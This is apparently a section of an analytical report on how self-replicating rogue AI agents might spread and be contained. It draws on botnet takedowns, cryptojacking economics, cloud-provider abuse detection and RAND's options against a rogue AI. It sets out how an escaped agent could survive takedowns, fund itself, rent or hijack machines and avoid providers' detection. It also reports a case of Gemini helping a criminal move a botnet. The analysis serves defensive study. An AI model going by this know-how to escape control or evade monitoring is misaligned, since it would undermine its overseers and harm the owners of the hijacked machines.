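The researchers also examined 45 botnets that were active at the time and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them just by taking over their domains. This was a forecast, and much of the data came from Damballa, a security company that employed one of the researchers. Still, it suggests that most criminals had not prepared for a thorough takedown, which could work very well when a botnet's machines had no other source of instructions.

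### Botnets without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine knows some of the others and passes commands on to them. The network has no central server to seize, and it keeps working when it loses some of its machines. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* calls this design much more resilient than one with several backup servers. His example is GameOver Zeus, which an international operation disabled in 2014. A modified version of its malware appeared within weeks.

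Sality lasted much longer, from at least 2003 until 31 August 2026, when authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted it with the security company CrowdStrike and the non-profit Shadowserver. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long survival to its peer-to-peer design. The defenders used that design to disrupt the botnet, by getting infected machines to connect to a sinkhole instead of one another. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

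The operation against Sality cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. At its peak, the botnet had given its operator access to as many as a million, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, the botnet had shrunk by about 98% before the takedown, probably because owners had cleaned or replaced their machines faster than Sality infected new ones.

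Sality's design therefore protected its operator's control much better than it protected the population of infected machines. In the birth-death model, a botnet can withstand police action for decades and still have an R below 1 for much of that time. The takedown did not clean the remaining machines, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning them as the longer task that was just beginning.

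A botnet can also lack a centre because many criminals run separate copies of the same malware. In June 2026, police and companies acted against Amadey and StealC, two programs whose makers sold them as a service. Microsoft linked the programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. CyberInsider reports that the security company ESET found 53 separate groups of Amadey servers and 73 of StealC servers, run by individual customers with no shared system behind them. Each group had an average of about 1,100 infected computers. Defenders had to find and disable nearly 200 active command servers, and a customer whose server they missed could have kept operating.

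### What studies of attack-for-hire services found

Researchers have measured the effects of police action more precisely for attack-for-hire services, or booters. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer can use one to flood a website or home internet connection with unwanted traffic. Many booters don't use a botnet, but they depend on domains, servers and operators much as botnets do.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used sensors to count attacks each week. It modelled the usual growth and seasonal pattern of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below that pattern. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model and four sets of attack data to study two later waves of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023.

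| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, with arrests (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
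| Police seize 49 domains (December 2022) | 20–40% | up to 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains (May 2023) | no clear fall | – |

Collier and colleagues first looked for drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidence. Other court cases in the same period had no visible effect. But differences between countries make a causal link more likely. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not clearly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, which the researchers attributed to revenge.

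None of these effects lasted more than a few months. If attacks fall by 32% for ten weeks and then return to their usual level, the total for the year is only about 6% lower. The longest effect followed the closure of the HackForums section where many booters had advertised. This removed a shared marketplace but didn't take any booter offline.

Attack numbers recovered partly because the services returned. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one booter seized in December 2018 was back among the million most visited websites three days later, under a new name. Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Visits to the new sites were 80–90% below the earlier level, so they had lost most of their customers. The total number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, probably because new booters and other kinds of attack made up the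 difference.

The other 23 booters seized in the first wave did not return. All 11 seized in the second wave, in May 2023, came back, typically within two days. Nine of them had already survived the first wave, so police were by then dealing mainly with operators who were willing and able to rebuild. Results from a first takedown can therefore make later ones look more promising than they are.

Vu and colleagues also caution that attacks often decline around Christmas, when the first wave took place, so their estimate of that wave's effect may be too high. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

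From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but according to Vu and colleagues, their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

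Cutting off payments also hurt the booters. PayPal closed many of their accounts, and only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Arrests and repeated operations

Arrests can remove the people who would otherwise rebuild a botnet, but others may replace them. Help Net Security's *Targeted online messaging dissuading young gamers from getting involved in cybercrime*, a summary of research by Collier and colleagues, reports that arrests reduced attacks only for a short time. Vu and colleagues found signs of a slower change in attitudes. Users of HackForums were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and some booter operators said they were leaving the business because of police action.

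Operation Endgame, which police forces in Europe and North America began in May 2024, combines arrests with repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* lists its main actions:

- In May 2024, police dismantled several botnets that together included millions of infected computers. They arrested four people and searched 16 premises.
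- In May 2025, they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued arrest warrants for 20 people. They also seized €3.5 million in cryptocurrency, which brought the total to €21.2 million.
- In November 2025, they took down 1,025 servers used by three kinds of malware. The main suspect behind one of them had been arrested in Greece a week earlier.
- In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, cleaned nearly 15,000 infected websites and restricted the use of more than €41 million in cryptocurrency.

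Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) dates the June action week to 15–19 June. In another phase in November 2026, police seized 218 domains and cleaned 681 websites in an operation against Gootloader and other malware, according to the Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

These figures count what police removed and don't show how many machines remained infected or how quickly criminals replaced the servers. Police said the May 2025 phase of Operation Endgame targeted new malware variants and "successor groups" that had emerged since the first phase. They had expected this and announced from the start that they would take further action.

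The interval between operations matters as much as their size. In the earlier example of an agent with R = 2, defenders who deleted 90% of copies each time would have to act every 92 days to prevent long-term growth. The phases of Operation Endgame listed here came five to 12 months apart, and most of them targeted different malware, so any one botnet would have had even longer to recover. This pace may be enough to wear down criminal groups who fear arrest, but it would be too slow to contain a population of agents that doubled every month.

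### TV boxes and other cheap Android devices

Some of the largest recent botnets consist of cheap Android devices, the kind of hardware on which Zhou and Freeman ran a language model. In March 2025, security companies disrupted part of BadBox 2.0, the largest known example, and estimated its size at about a million devices. Google sued the botnet's operators that July and counted more than ten million. The first operation clearly had not ended the botnet, though it may not have grown tenfold, since Google and the security companies may have counted devices differently.

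In November 2026, security companies and Japan's National Police Agency disrupted XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries. According to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026), the companies concluded with high confidence that the devices' manufacturer had built and run the botnet for profit. Muncaster's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as the Chinese company Videostrong and reports that Google has banned it.

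If malware is part of the system that came with a device, owners can't remove it by resetting the device, and the company that would normally supply a security update is the one that installed the malware. A ban can reduce future sales of infected devices, but those already in use stay online until their owners disconnect them or throw them away. It is too early to know whether anyone will regain control of XCPE's devices.

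A takedown that only redirects a botnet's traffic leaves any weakness in the infected devices unfixed, as the overlap between Conficker and GameOver Zeus infections illustrated. An AI agent might be able to exploit the same weakness.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most takedowns cut infected machines off from the people who control them, which would do little against a self-propagating agent that runs its own model. If police seized a server its creator had used, the existing copies could keep working and making new ones, so neither b nor d would necessarily change.

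Arresting people and seizing money would help against an agent only while it depended on a person. In rogue replication, any surviving copy could begin rebuilding the population. The booter operators who quit in 2022 and 2023 did so partly because they feared prison, but the threat of prison would not influence an agent in the same way.

Defenders could still look for something that many copies share, such as the few machines with graphics cards that the Toronto worm's weaker copies relied on. Copies might also rent machines from the same provider, pay from the same account or download their weights from the same site. Cutting off a shared resource could disrupt the copies in the same way that shutting down a single command server disrupts a botnet, but only until they found a replacement.

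Defenders could also exploit communication between copies. CrowdStrike was able to take over Sality because the botnet's infected machines accepted messages from one another. Copies that worked alone would not have this weakness, but they also couldn't share discoveries or act jointly, which might otherwise raise b.

The experience with booters also suggests that the first operation against an agent would be the most effective, because it would remove the copies that are easiest to find, such as those on closely monitored machines. The remaining copies would be on neglected devices or with inattentive providers, where they last longer. Defenders who calculated d from the first operation would then overestimate how quickly they could remove the rest.

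#### An AI-assisted botnet recovery

AI has already helped one criminal replace a botnet's server faster. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* examines logs from March and April 2026 in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. When security software began to block the botnet's connections, the criminal asked the AI to move it to a new server, which was running six minutes later. All eight computers had reconnected after two hours and 40 minutes, which included a long break the criminal took.

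Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but have less impact when attackers can rebuild so quickly. For comparison, the booters that returned in December 2022 took a median of 19 hours. However, the rebuild Trend Micro describes was a planned move of a tiny botnet, and the old server was still working. A criminal who had lost the server to police might have found it much harder to regain contact with the infected computers.

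The AI also did not spread or act on its own, since the criminal set its goals throughout. It refused a request to build a self-spreading program, and the criminal moved on to other tasks. The case is evidence about how fast a botnet can recover with AI assistance, but does not give an estimate of R for an agent.

#### Shutdown systems at AI companies

AI companies have begun to prepare for agents that escape their controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its response system after the Hugging Face incident and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Another AI system monitors the agents for suspicious behaviour. The article says a powerful AI system runs on many computers, with "no single plug to pull", so companies are combining several layers of defence.

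Such measures cannot reach an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

### RAND's options for an extreme case

If an agent had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that compete with or remove the rogue system.

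#### Damaging electronics

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a pulse of at least 75% of peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Even then, the effect on computers would be highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Damage to power grids and communications could cripple the response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers the option unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and notes that cutting power to a data centre would make more sense if defenders knew where the AI was running.

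In the birth-death model, the pulse would be a one-off loss. It would also destroy some of the machines available to the agent, but shielded copies and backups could start growing again once people restored power and replaced equipment.

#### Shutting down the internet

Cutting connections would reduce b, since copies could no longer reach most new machines. But the internet can't be shut off from one central point. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables.

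The domain name system might be the easiest target for the United States, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But many networks keep copies of the information, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. An agent could also use numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting the busiest exchanges, which carry much of the traffic, would slow the agent down, but other routes would remain.

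An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, industry and military operations. It would also leave existing copies in place, and defenders would have to find and remove them without the internet. Since most machines get their security updates online, a shutdown that lowers b could also lower the removal rate.

#### Sending other AI systems after it

The third option is to release software that spreads to the same machines as the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another, called hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. In the model, digital vermin would lower the ceiling on the population, and hunter/killer AI would raise the removal rate, possibly for long enough to push R below 1.

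Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. They are also the most speculative, because nobody has built one for this purpose. To compete with a capable rogue AI, a hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines.

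#### Preparing in advance

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and plan joint responses before a crisis. His scenario is more extreme than most self-replication scenarios. It assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the US government, is spreading worldwide and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which would be more relevant to a smaller outbreak.

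Governments would first have to recognise that they were dealing with AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to identify the source of the attack to decide how other countries should be involved. RAND told them that uncontrolled agents were responsible only after about a week of game time. The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in the same amount of time.

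## What does malicious cryptocurrency mining show about the value of stolen computing power?

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computing power without permission to mine cryptocurrency. It is better evidence of what stolen computing power is worth than the history of takedowns, which shows how botnets lose and regain machines but gives little evidence of the value of their computing power. Mining software on a hijacked machine uses the owner's processor and electricity, as an AI agent would. Its earnings often leave a public record, so researchers have been able to measure them.

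### Why mining pays on stolen machines

In a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. Each guess is called a hash. A single PC might not win in a century, so most miners join a pool, which divides the work among its members and shares out the coins according to how much each has done. The expected income from one computer is:

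income per day = 86,400 × h × c × p

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, h is how many million hashes the computer makes per second, c is the expected number of coins per million hashes, and p is the price of a coin. As more computing power joins the network, the puzzle becomes harder and c falls.

People who mine cryptocurrency on their own computers have to pay for the hardware and electricity. On a hijacked computer, the owner pays for both, so a criminal can profit from mining even when people using their own computers would lose money.

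*BOTCOIN* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014) reports that the ZeroAccess botnet mined at an average of about 3 billion hashes per second for a year, equal to 750 ordinary processors running non-stop. Huang's 2017 dissertation, *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities*, which reprints the study in full, assumes that each processor used 30 watts and that electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

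| | Whole operation, one year | Per processor, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mining income | about $8,300 | 3.0 cents |
| Victims' electricity | $19,710 | 7.2 cents |

Anyone paying for the electricity would have lost about four cents per processor per day, even with free hardware. The criminals' main cost was getting control of the machines. At the time, infected PCs in Asia sold for $5 to $10 per thousand, or at most one cent each, so a PC that mined non-stop at this rate would have earned back its price within a day.

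### What Bitcoin botnets earned

Huang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 malicious programs that mined Bitcoin. They worked out which accounts received the coins, partly by running the programs in isolation and partly by asking mining pool operators. They then traced payments from the pools to those accounts in Bitcoin's public ledger. Their totals are minimums because they could not identify every account or payment.

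Researchers found nine major malicious mining operations, which together with some 80 smaller ones earned at least 4,500 bitcoins between December 2011 and November 2013. The coins were worth about $118,000 when the mining pools paid them out. The total leaves out most of the earnings of DLoad.asia, an early operation. A pool operator attributed at least 10,000 bitcoins to it, mined when each was worth about a dollar.

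Two botnets, BMControl and Fareit, accounted for about 65% of the $118,000, while the smaller operations shared about 14%. Huang notes that the mining involved hundreds of thousands of infected computers, so the average computer brought in well under a dollar. By comparison, spam earned botnet operators millions of dollars.

The botnets that Huang and colleagues tracked never produced more than 0.4% of a day's new bitcoins. Güring and Grigg had predicted in *Bitcoin & Gresham's Law* (2011) that botnets with free electricity would drive out honest miners and cause Bitcoin to collapse. But honest miners bought specialised chips so much more efficient than ordinary processors that free electricity could not make up the difference.

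Huang and colleagues estimated that the mining income from one ordinary processor fell from 20 cents a day to 0.2 cents. The price of a bitcoin rose from about $10 to about $1,000 over the two years of the study, but the difficulty of the mining puzzle rose even faster. According to UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*, a botnet of 10,000 PCs could make about $100 a day at the height of the boom and less than $10 by February 2014.

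These figures imply an economic version of the epidemic threshold. Suppose a criminal buys infected PCs for one cent each and keeps each one for a week, which is about the median lifetime that Huang tentatively suggests. At one cent a day, a PC earns seven cents, enough to buy seven more. At 0.1 cents a day, it earns 0.7 cents, which is less than the cost of replacing it, so a botnet funded only by mining would shrink.

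The security company McAfee reached a similar conclusion, according to The Register (2014). Even with free hardware and power, the difficulty of mining and the loss of machines to malware detection made a profit nearly impossible. Huang expected mining to continue as a sideline on machines that criminals had already infected for spam or fraud, because it used processing power those activities left idle.

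### The move to Monero

Mining on ordinary computers became attractive again with newer currencies, especially Monero, which appeared in 2014. Its mining puzzle required memory as well as processing power, which removed much of the advantage of specialised chips. Monero also hides who pays whom. During 2017, the total value of all cryptocurrencies rose from about $18 billion to more than $600 billion, which attracted more criminals to mining, according to Secureworks' *Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Landscape*.

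Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues estimated in *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) that a botnet of 10,000 slow PCs could mine at least $854 worth of Monero a day in September 2017, or 8.5 cents per machine. Renting that many infected PCs cost about $67 a day, or 0.7 cents per machine. Kaspersky's *“Mining” Botnets are Back* (2017) gives a higher estimate of up to $30,000 a month for a botnet of 4,000 machines, or about 25 cents per machine per day.

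These are estimates of what a botnet could earn. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) measured what criminals had received in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million as mining programs or related tools. They extracted the accounts receiving the coins from these samples, and grouped samples that shared accounts, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns. Monero's ledger hides payments, but many mining pools publish how much they have paid each account.

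The 2,235 Monero campaigns with known payments had received about 741,000 coins, more than 4% of all Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the prices on the days of payment, or at an average price where the date was unknown. The true total is probably higher, because some mining pools publish no payment data. The malware used nearly 5,000 different email addresses as account names at one such pool.

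The ten largest campaigns received about 60% of the coins, while most of the others earned little. The largest, which the researchers named Freebuf, received 22% of the coins, worth about $20 million.

| Monero received | Campaigns | Lasted less than a year | Lasted three years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 coins | 2,013 | 70% | 0.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11% | 6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2% | 17% |
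| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 73% |

The paper's text puts the share of campaigns that collected fewer than 100 coins at 99%, but its breakdown gives 90%. The most successful campaigns lasted much longer than the rest. They collected more coins partly because they had more time, and those that started in 2014 also mined when Monero was easier to obtain.

The coins' value depended heavily on when the criminals mined them. One campaign, which started in 2014 when Monero was still very cheap, received 20,694 coins worth about $38,000. Another, which started two years later, received 23,300 coins worth about $2 million.

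### What reduced the trade

The price of Monero passed $400 in January 2018 and was around $50 a year later. If nothing else had changed, a hijacked computer would have earned about an eighth as much.

Monero's developers changed its mining puzzle in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019 to keep specialised chips from taking over. Each change required miners to update their software, which was harder for criminals because they had to update every infected machine. If they had paid someone else to install the malware, they might have had to pay again. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that 28% of all campaigns were active after the first change, 11% after the second and 3.5% after the third.

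They attribute most of the decline to these changes and suggest making them more often. But the percentages also count campaigns that had already ended for other reasons, and Monero's price was falling for much of the same period. Their data also stop a few weeks after the third change, and some criminals may have updated their miners later. The changes probably hurt the trade, but these figures overstate how much.

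Mining pools could cut off a criminal's income by banning the account, but many were reluctant to do so. When one pool banned a Bitcoin botnet known as HitmanUK, the botnet knocked the pool offline for several hours, and the pool's operator restored the account. HitmanUK had earned only four bitcoins, worth $362 at the time. After speaking to two pool administrators, Konoth and colleagues concluded that some may not care about botnets, since botnets increase the pool's profits.

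Bans had limited effect even when pools cooperated. After Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf's accounts, one pool banned two of them in October 2018. More than 13,000 internet addresses had connected to these two accounts, but the accounts had received only about 1% of the campaign's coins. The operator moved to another pool. Payments to the campaign then fell considerably, but Monero changed its mining puzzle that same month, so the ban may not have been the main cause. A second campaign also moved to another pool and kept earning.

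Mining in web browsers depended much more on one company. Coinhive offered a script that website owners could add to their pages to mine Monero on visitors' computers. Criminals also placed the script on websites without permission, and it accounted for more than two-thirds of cryptojacking before the company closed in March 2019. Coinhive blamed its closure on the fall in Monero's price and the changes to Monero's mining puzzle.

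Browser mining had never paid well per visitor. Konoth and colleagues estimated that 10,000 people who each stayed on a page for five minutes would earn its owner about $1.30, after Coinhive's 30% fee. A single pop-up advert shown to the same visitors would bring in 2.7 times as much. The mining also stopped when the visitor left the page.

All these measures reduced what criminals earned but did not directly remove software from infected machines. Konoth and colleagues persuaded a pool to stop paying a botnet of Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), but the botnet kept mining and the pool kept the proceeds. Malware that used an outdated version of Monero's puzzle could also keep using a victim's electricity without earning anything. A fall in income can stop a criminal from buying or infecting more machines, which lowers b, but it doesn't raise the removal rate d. An agent that took over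 machines for its own use could keep spreading even if it earned nothing.

### Competition for the same machines

Two mining programs on one computer share its processor, so each earns less. Some mining malware therefore removes its rivals. In 2019, for example, security researchers found that malware from the Pacha group was removing miners that the Rocke group had installed on Linux servers. The malware on the Raspberry Pis also locked other people out of each device it took over.

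This rivalry suggests that the supply of easily accessible machines is limited. If two groups each held a random 1% of all vulnerable machines, only one in a hundred of each group's machines would also have the other's miner. Groups that often encounter rivals must either hold a much larger share or be looking for the same easy targets.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a criminal who controls a machine can remove a rival's malware with almost no effort, and so might include this function even if it was rarely needed. The evidence also doesn't show how many machines remain for an attacker who can use other weaknesses, as the Toronto worm did.

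Miners would compete with an AI agent for computing power and could also remove it. Running a language model keeps the processor busy, as mining does, so a miner that shuts down other demanding programs could stop the agent without identifying it. Even if both kept running, the agent would work more slowly and take longer to produce its next copy.

### Cryptojacking in 2026

Cryptojacking has continued, and attackers now often target the servers that companies use for AI. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that malware called PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. The malware mines cryptocurrency on infected servers and uses them to look for new victims. Researchers at the security company Black Lotus Labs found that most of these servers seemed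 to be running outdated versions of AI software such as Ollama, which runs language models, and LiteLLM, which forwards requests to them.

Companies had set up at least some of these servers to run language models, but the attacker used them for mining. This fits the idea that mining is an easier way to make money from a stolen server, although Black Lotus Labs also considers the servers valuable as sources of intelligence. The 3,400 figure counts every server infected since April, so it doesn't show how many were infected at once or for how long.

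In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that attackers had similarly misused gateways to Amazon's service for AI models, and had also used them for mining.

Other attackers target graphics processors, which can do far more work than ordinary processors. Huang calculated that, at the end of 2013, a PC with a suitable graphics card could earn about 7.8 cents a day from Bitcoin, compared with 0.3 cents for a basic PC without one. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes malware that mines on victims' servers and hides its use of their Nvidia cards.

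Owners who check their cards' activity can therefore miss an infection if they rely on usage figures from the infected machine. An electricity meter or a cloud provider's own monitoring could still reveal the mining. The average duration of such infections is unknown.

Bitcoin thieves now have little reason to infect ordinary computers. *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 an unknown attacker has been diverting the work of legitimate Bitcoin miners on several continents and collecting their rewards. The attacker gets the output of specialised machines without taking control of them.

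### Why running a language model is different

Mining suits a botnet because the work splits into small, independent jobs. The devices don't need to communicate with one another, and they exchange only small messages with the mining pool. The pool gives slow devices easier puzzles than fast ones and pays each device according to the work it completes. Konoth and colleagues estimated that 10,000 devices as slow as a Raspberry Pi could earn at least $180 a day, or 1.8 cents per device.

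A language model is harder to split across machines than cryptocurrency mining is. Machines that run one model together, like the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, depend on one another for every token, so the model stops if any of them drops out.

Losing machines hurts an AI agent much more than a miner. If a mining botnet of 15,000 equal devices loses half of them at random, its income falls by half. If the same devices were running 1,000 copies of a model, each split across a group of 15, each group would have about a one in 33,000 chance of keeping all its devices, so every copy would almost certainly stop. The remaining 7,500 devices could form 500 new groups, but only if they could find one another and replace the missing parts of the model.

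A single machine with enough memory avoids this problem, but its memory speed limits how fast the model can run, because the machine has to read all the parameters in use to generate each token. A PC that reads 50 gigabytes per second from memory can therefore generate at most about 11 tokens per second with a 4.5-gigabyte model, however fast its processor is.

The other main difference is how the work earns money. A mining pool pays for every valid result, so the miner doesn't have to find a customer. Running a language model earns money only if someone pays for the output or the agent makes money from it in some other way.

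If a customer paid a hypothetical 10 cents per million tokens, the PC generating 11 tokens per second could earn about 9.5 cents a day, close to the 8.5 cents that Konoth and colleagues estimated for a slow PC mining Monero in 2017. But the PC would have to run all day, and a buyer would have to take every token from an unreliable and possibly illegal service. The PC also couldn't be used to set up new copies while it was working for customers.

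Renting a botnet to run many AI agents could cost more than renting proper hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimated that more than two million TV boxes and similar devices could together match only about 40 H100 cards. At the $67 a day per 10,000 machines that Konoth and colleagues cite, two million devices would cost about $13,400 a day, or nearly $14 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. Cloud companies rent H100s for a few dollars an hour. The botnet price is old and applies to PCs, but it would have to be several times lower for the TV boxes to be cheaper.

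Criminals will hijack computers even when each one earns them little. They infected hundreds of thousands of machines to mine Bitcoin, though the mining earned well under a dollar per machine. A self-propagating agent could use stolen machines that earn nothing, as long as they run a model well enough, and for long enough, to produce another copy.

### What cheaper computing would change

The technical limits would weaken most if a capable model needed less memory. If a model able to copy itself fitted on one cheap device, the agent would no longer have to keep a group of machines connected, and losing one machine would end only one copy. More memory in ordinary devices would have the same effect, and either change would let more machines run an agent.

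Halving the data a model reads for each token and doubling the speed of memory would also make the model about four times as fast. If the 28 to 51 hours that Zhou and Freeman estimated for one installation depended only on the model's speed, the time would fall to between 7 and 13 hours. An agent limited mainly by installation time would then have an R up to four times as high, if its copies lasted as long as before. Faster home internet connections would also help, especially for models split across several households.

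If a market bought small amounts of inference automatically and paid in cryptocurrency without checking who the seller was, hijacked machines could earn money by running a language model almost as easily as by mining. Criminals would then have more reason to take over machines with graphics cards, and an agent could sell spare capacity to pay for things it couldn't steal.

Cheaper computing could also make stolen machines less valuable, as happened when specialised chips took over Bitcoin mining. If data centres can generate tokens at a tiny fraction of today's cost, buyers will pay less for the output of a hijacked PC. This would discourage criminals who want to sell that output, but it wouldn't affect an agent that uses the PC only to run and copy itself.

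## How well do cloud providers find and remove abusive customers?

A cloud provider can remove an AI agent from its machines without a court order or the customer's help. If the agent keeps paying its bills, how long a copy lasts on a rented machine therefore depends mostly on how soon the provider notices it.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers know about their customers, using privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. The table summarises its findings.

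| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Activity across a group of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
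| Activity inside one machine | How busy its processor and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The computation itself | Code, data, the model in use | Normally not | – |

When a rented machine attacks someone, the victim or a security company can also report its IP address to the provider. An agent that broke into other computers would prompt such reports, but one that only rented machines and did ordinary paid work might not.

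Providers design their services so that they can't read a customer's code or data. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware blocks the provider's access. Providers routinely close accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. But they consider it currently impossible for a provider to cut off a particular model because it is behaving dangerously (for example, like a computer worm) without looking at the customer's code or data.

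Usage patterns can reveal something about a computation without exposing its content. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using measurements from inside the machines. They warn that results may be worse in a commercial data centre, where customers and hardware vary more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high.

Because abuse is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose ten of a provider's 100,000 customers are rogue agents, and a test catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. The provider would have to investigate about 5,000 customers, of whom only about one in 500 would be a rogue agent.

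Even this example assumes a test for rogue agents that nobody has built. Existing methods identify the kind of work a machine is doing, but a rogue agent running an open-weight model does the same kind of work as a company running that model for its customers. The provider would have to judge from other signs, such as a suspicious payment or a complaint.

### What the public figures measure

In 2021 Google examined 50 rented cloud machines that attackers had recently taken over from customers, and CPO Magazine reports that 86% of them were mining cryptocurrency. Attackers sometimes installed the mining software within 22 seconds of getting in, according to a Google Cloud post that Rosenblatt co-wrote. No human defender could respond that quickly, so the provider can only limit how long the mining lasts.

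The 86% figure is rough because the sample had only 50 machines, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The sample also includes only break-ins that someone had noticed, and mining is easy to notice because it keeps processors busy and runs up the customer's bill. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes less noticeable kinds of abuse, such as employees who use cloud storage to steal data, and North Korean attackers who got into a company's cloud systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency. These need little computing power, whereas an agent that runs a language model needs a lot, so it would look more like a miner.

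Microsoft says it blocked about 1.6 million attempts per hour by bots to open accounts in the year to April 2025. How effective this was depends on how many attempts succeeded. If Microsoft blocked 99.9% of them, about 1,600 an hour still got through.

Estimating a removal rate requires knowing how long abusive accounts last before the provider closes them, and none of these figures measures that. Suppose a copy running on rented servers needs 30 days to get enough money to produce a successor. If providers close its accounts after 20 days on average, R is about 0.7 and the population shrinks. If they take 60 days, R is 2 and it grows.

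### Free trials

A free trial may not require payment details, which removes one of the provider's main checks. Criminals have used trials to mine cryptocurrency. By early 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks had linked one group to more than 130,000 accounts on services such as Heroku and GitHub, many of them free.

Heroku, which hosts customers' applications, ended its free plans in November 2022, citing the effort of dealing with fraud and abuse as one reason. This removed the abusive free accounts, but students and hobbyists lost free access too.

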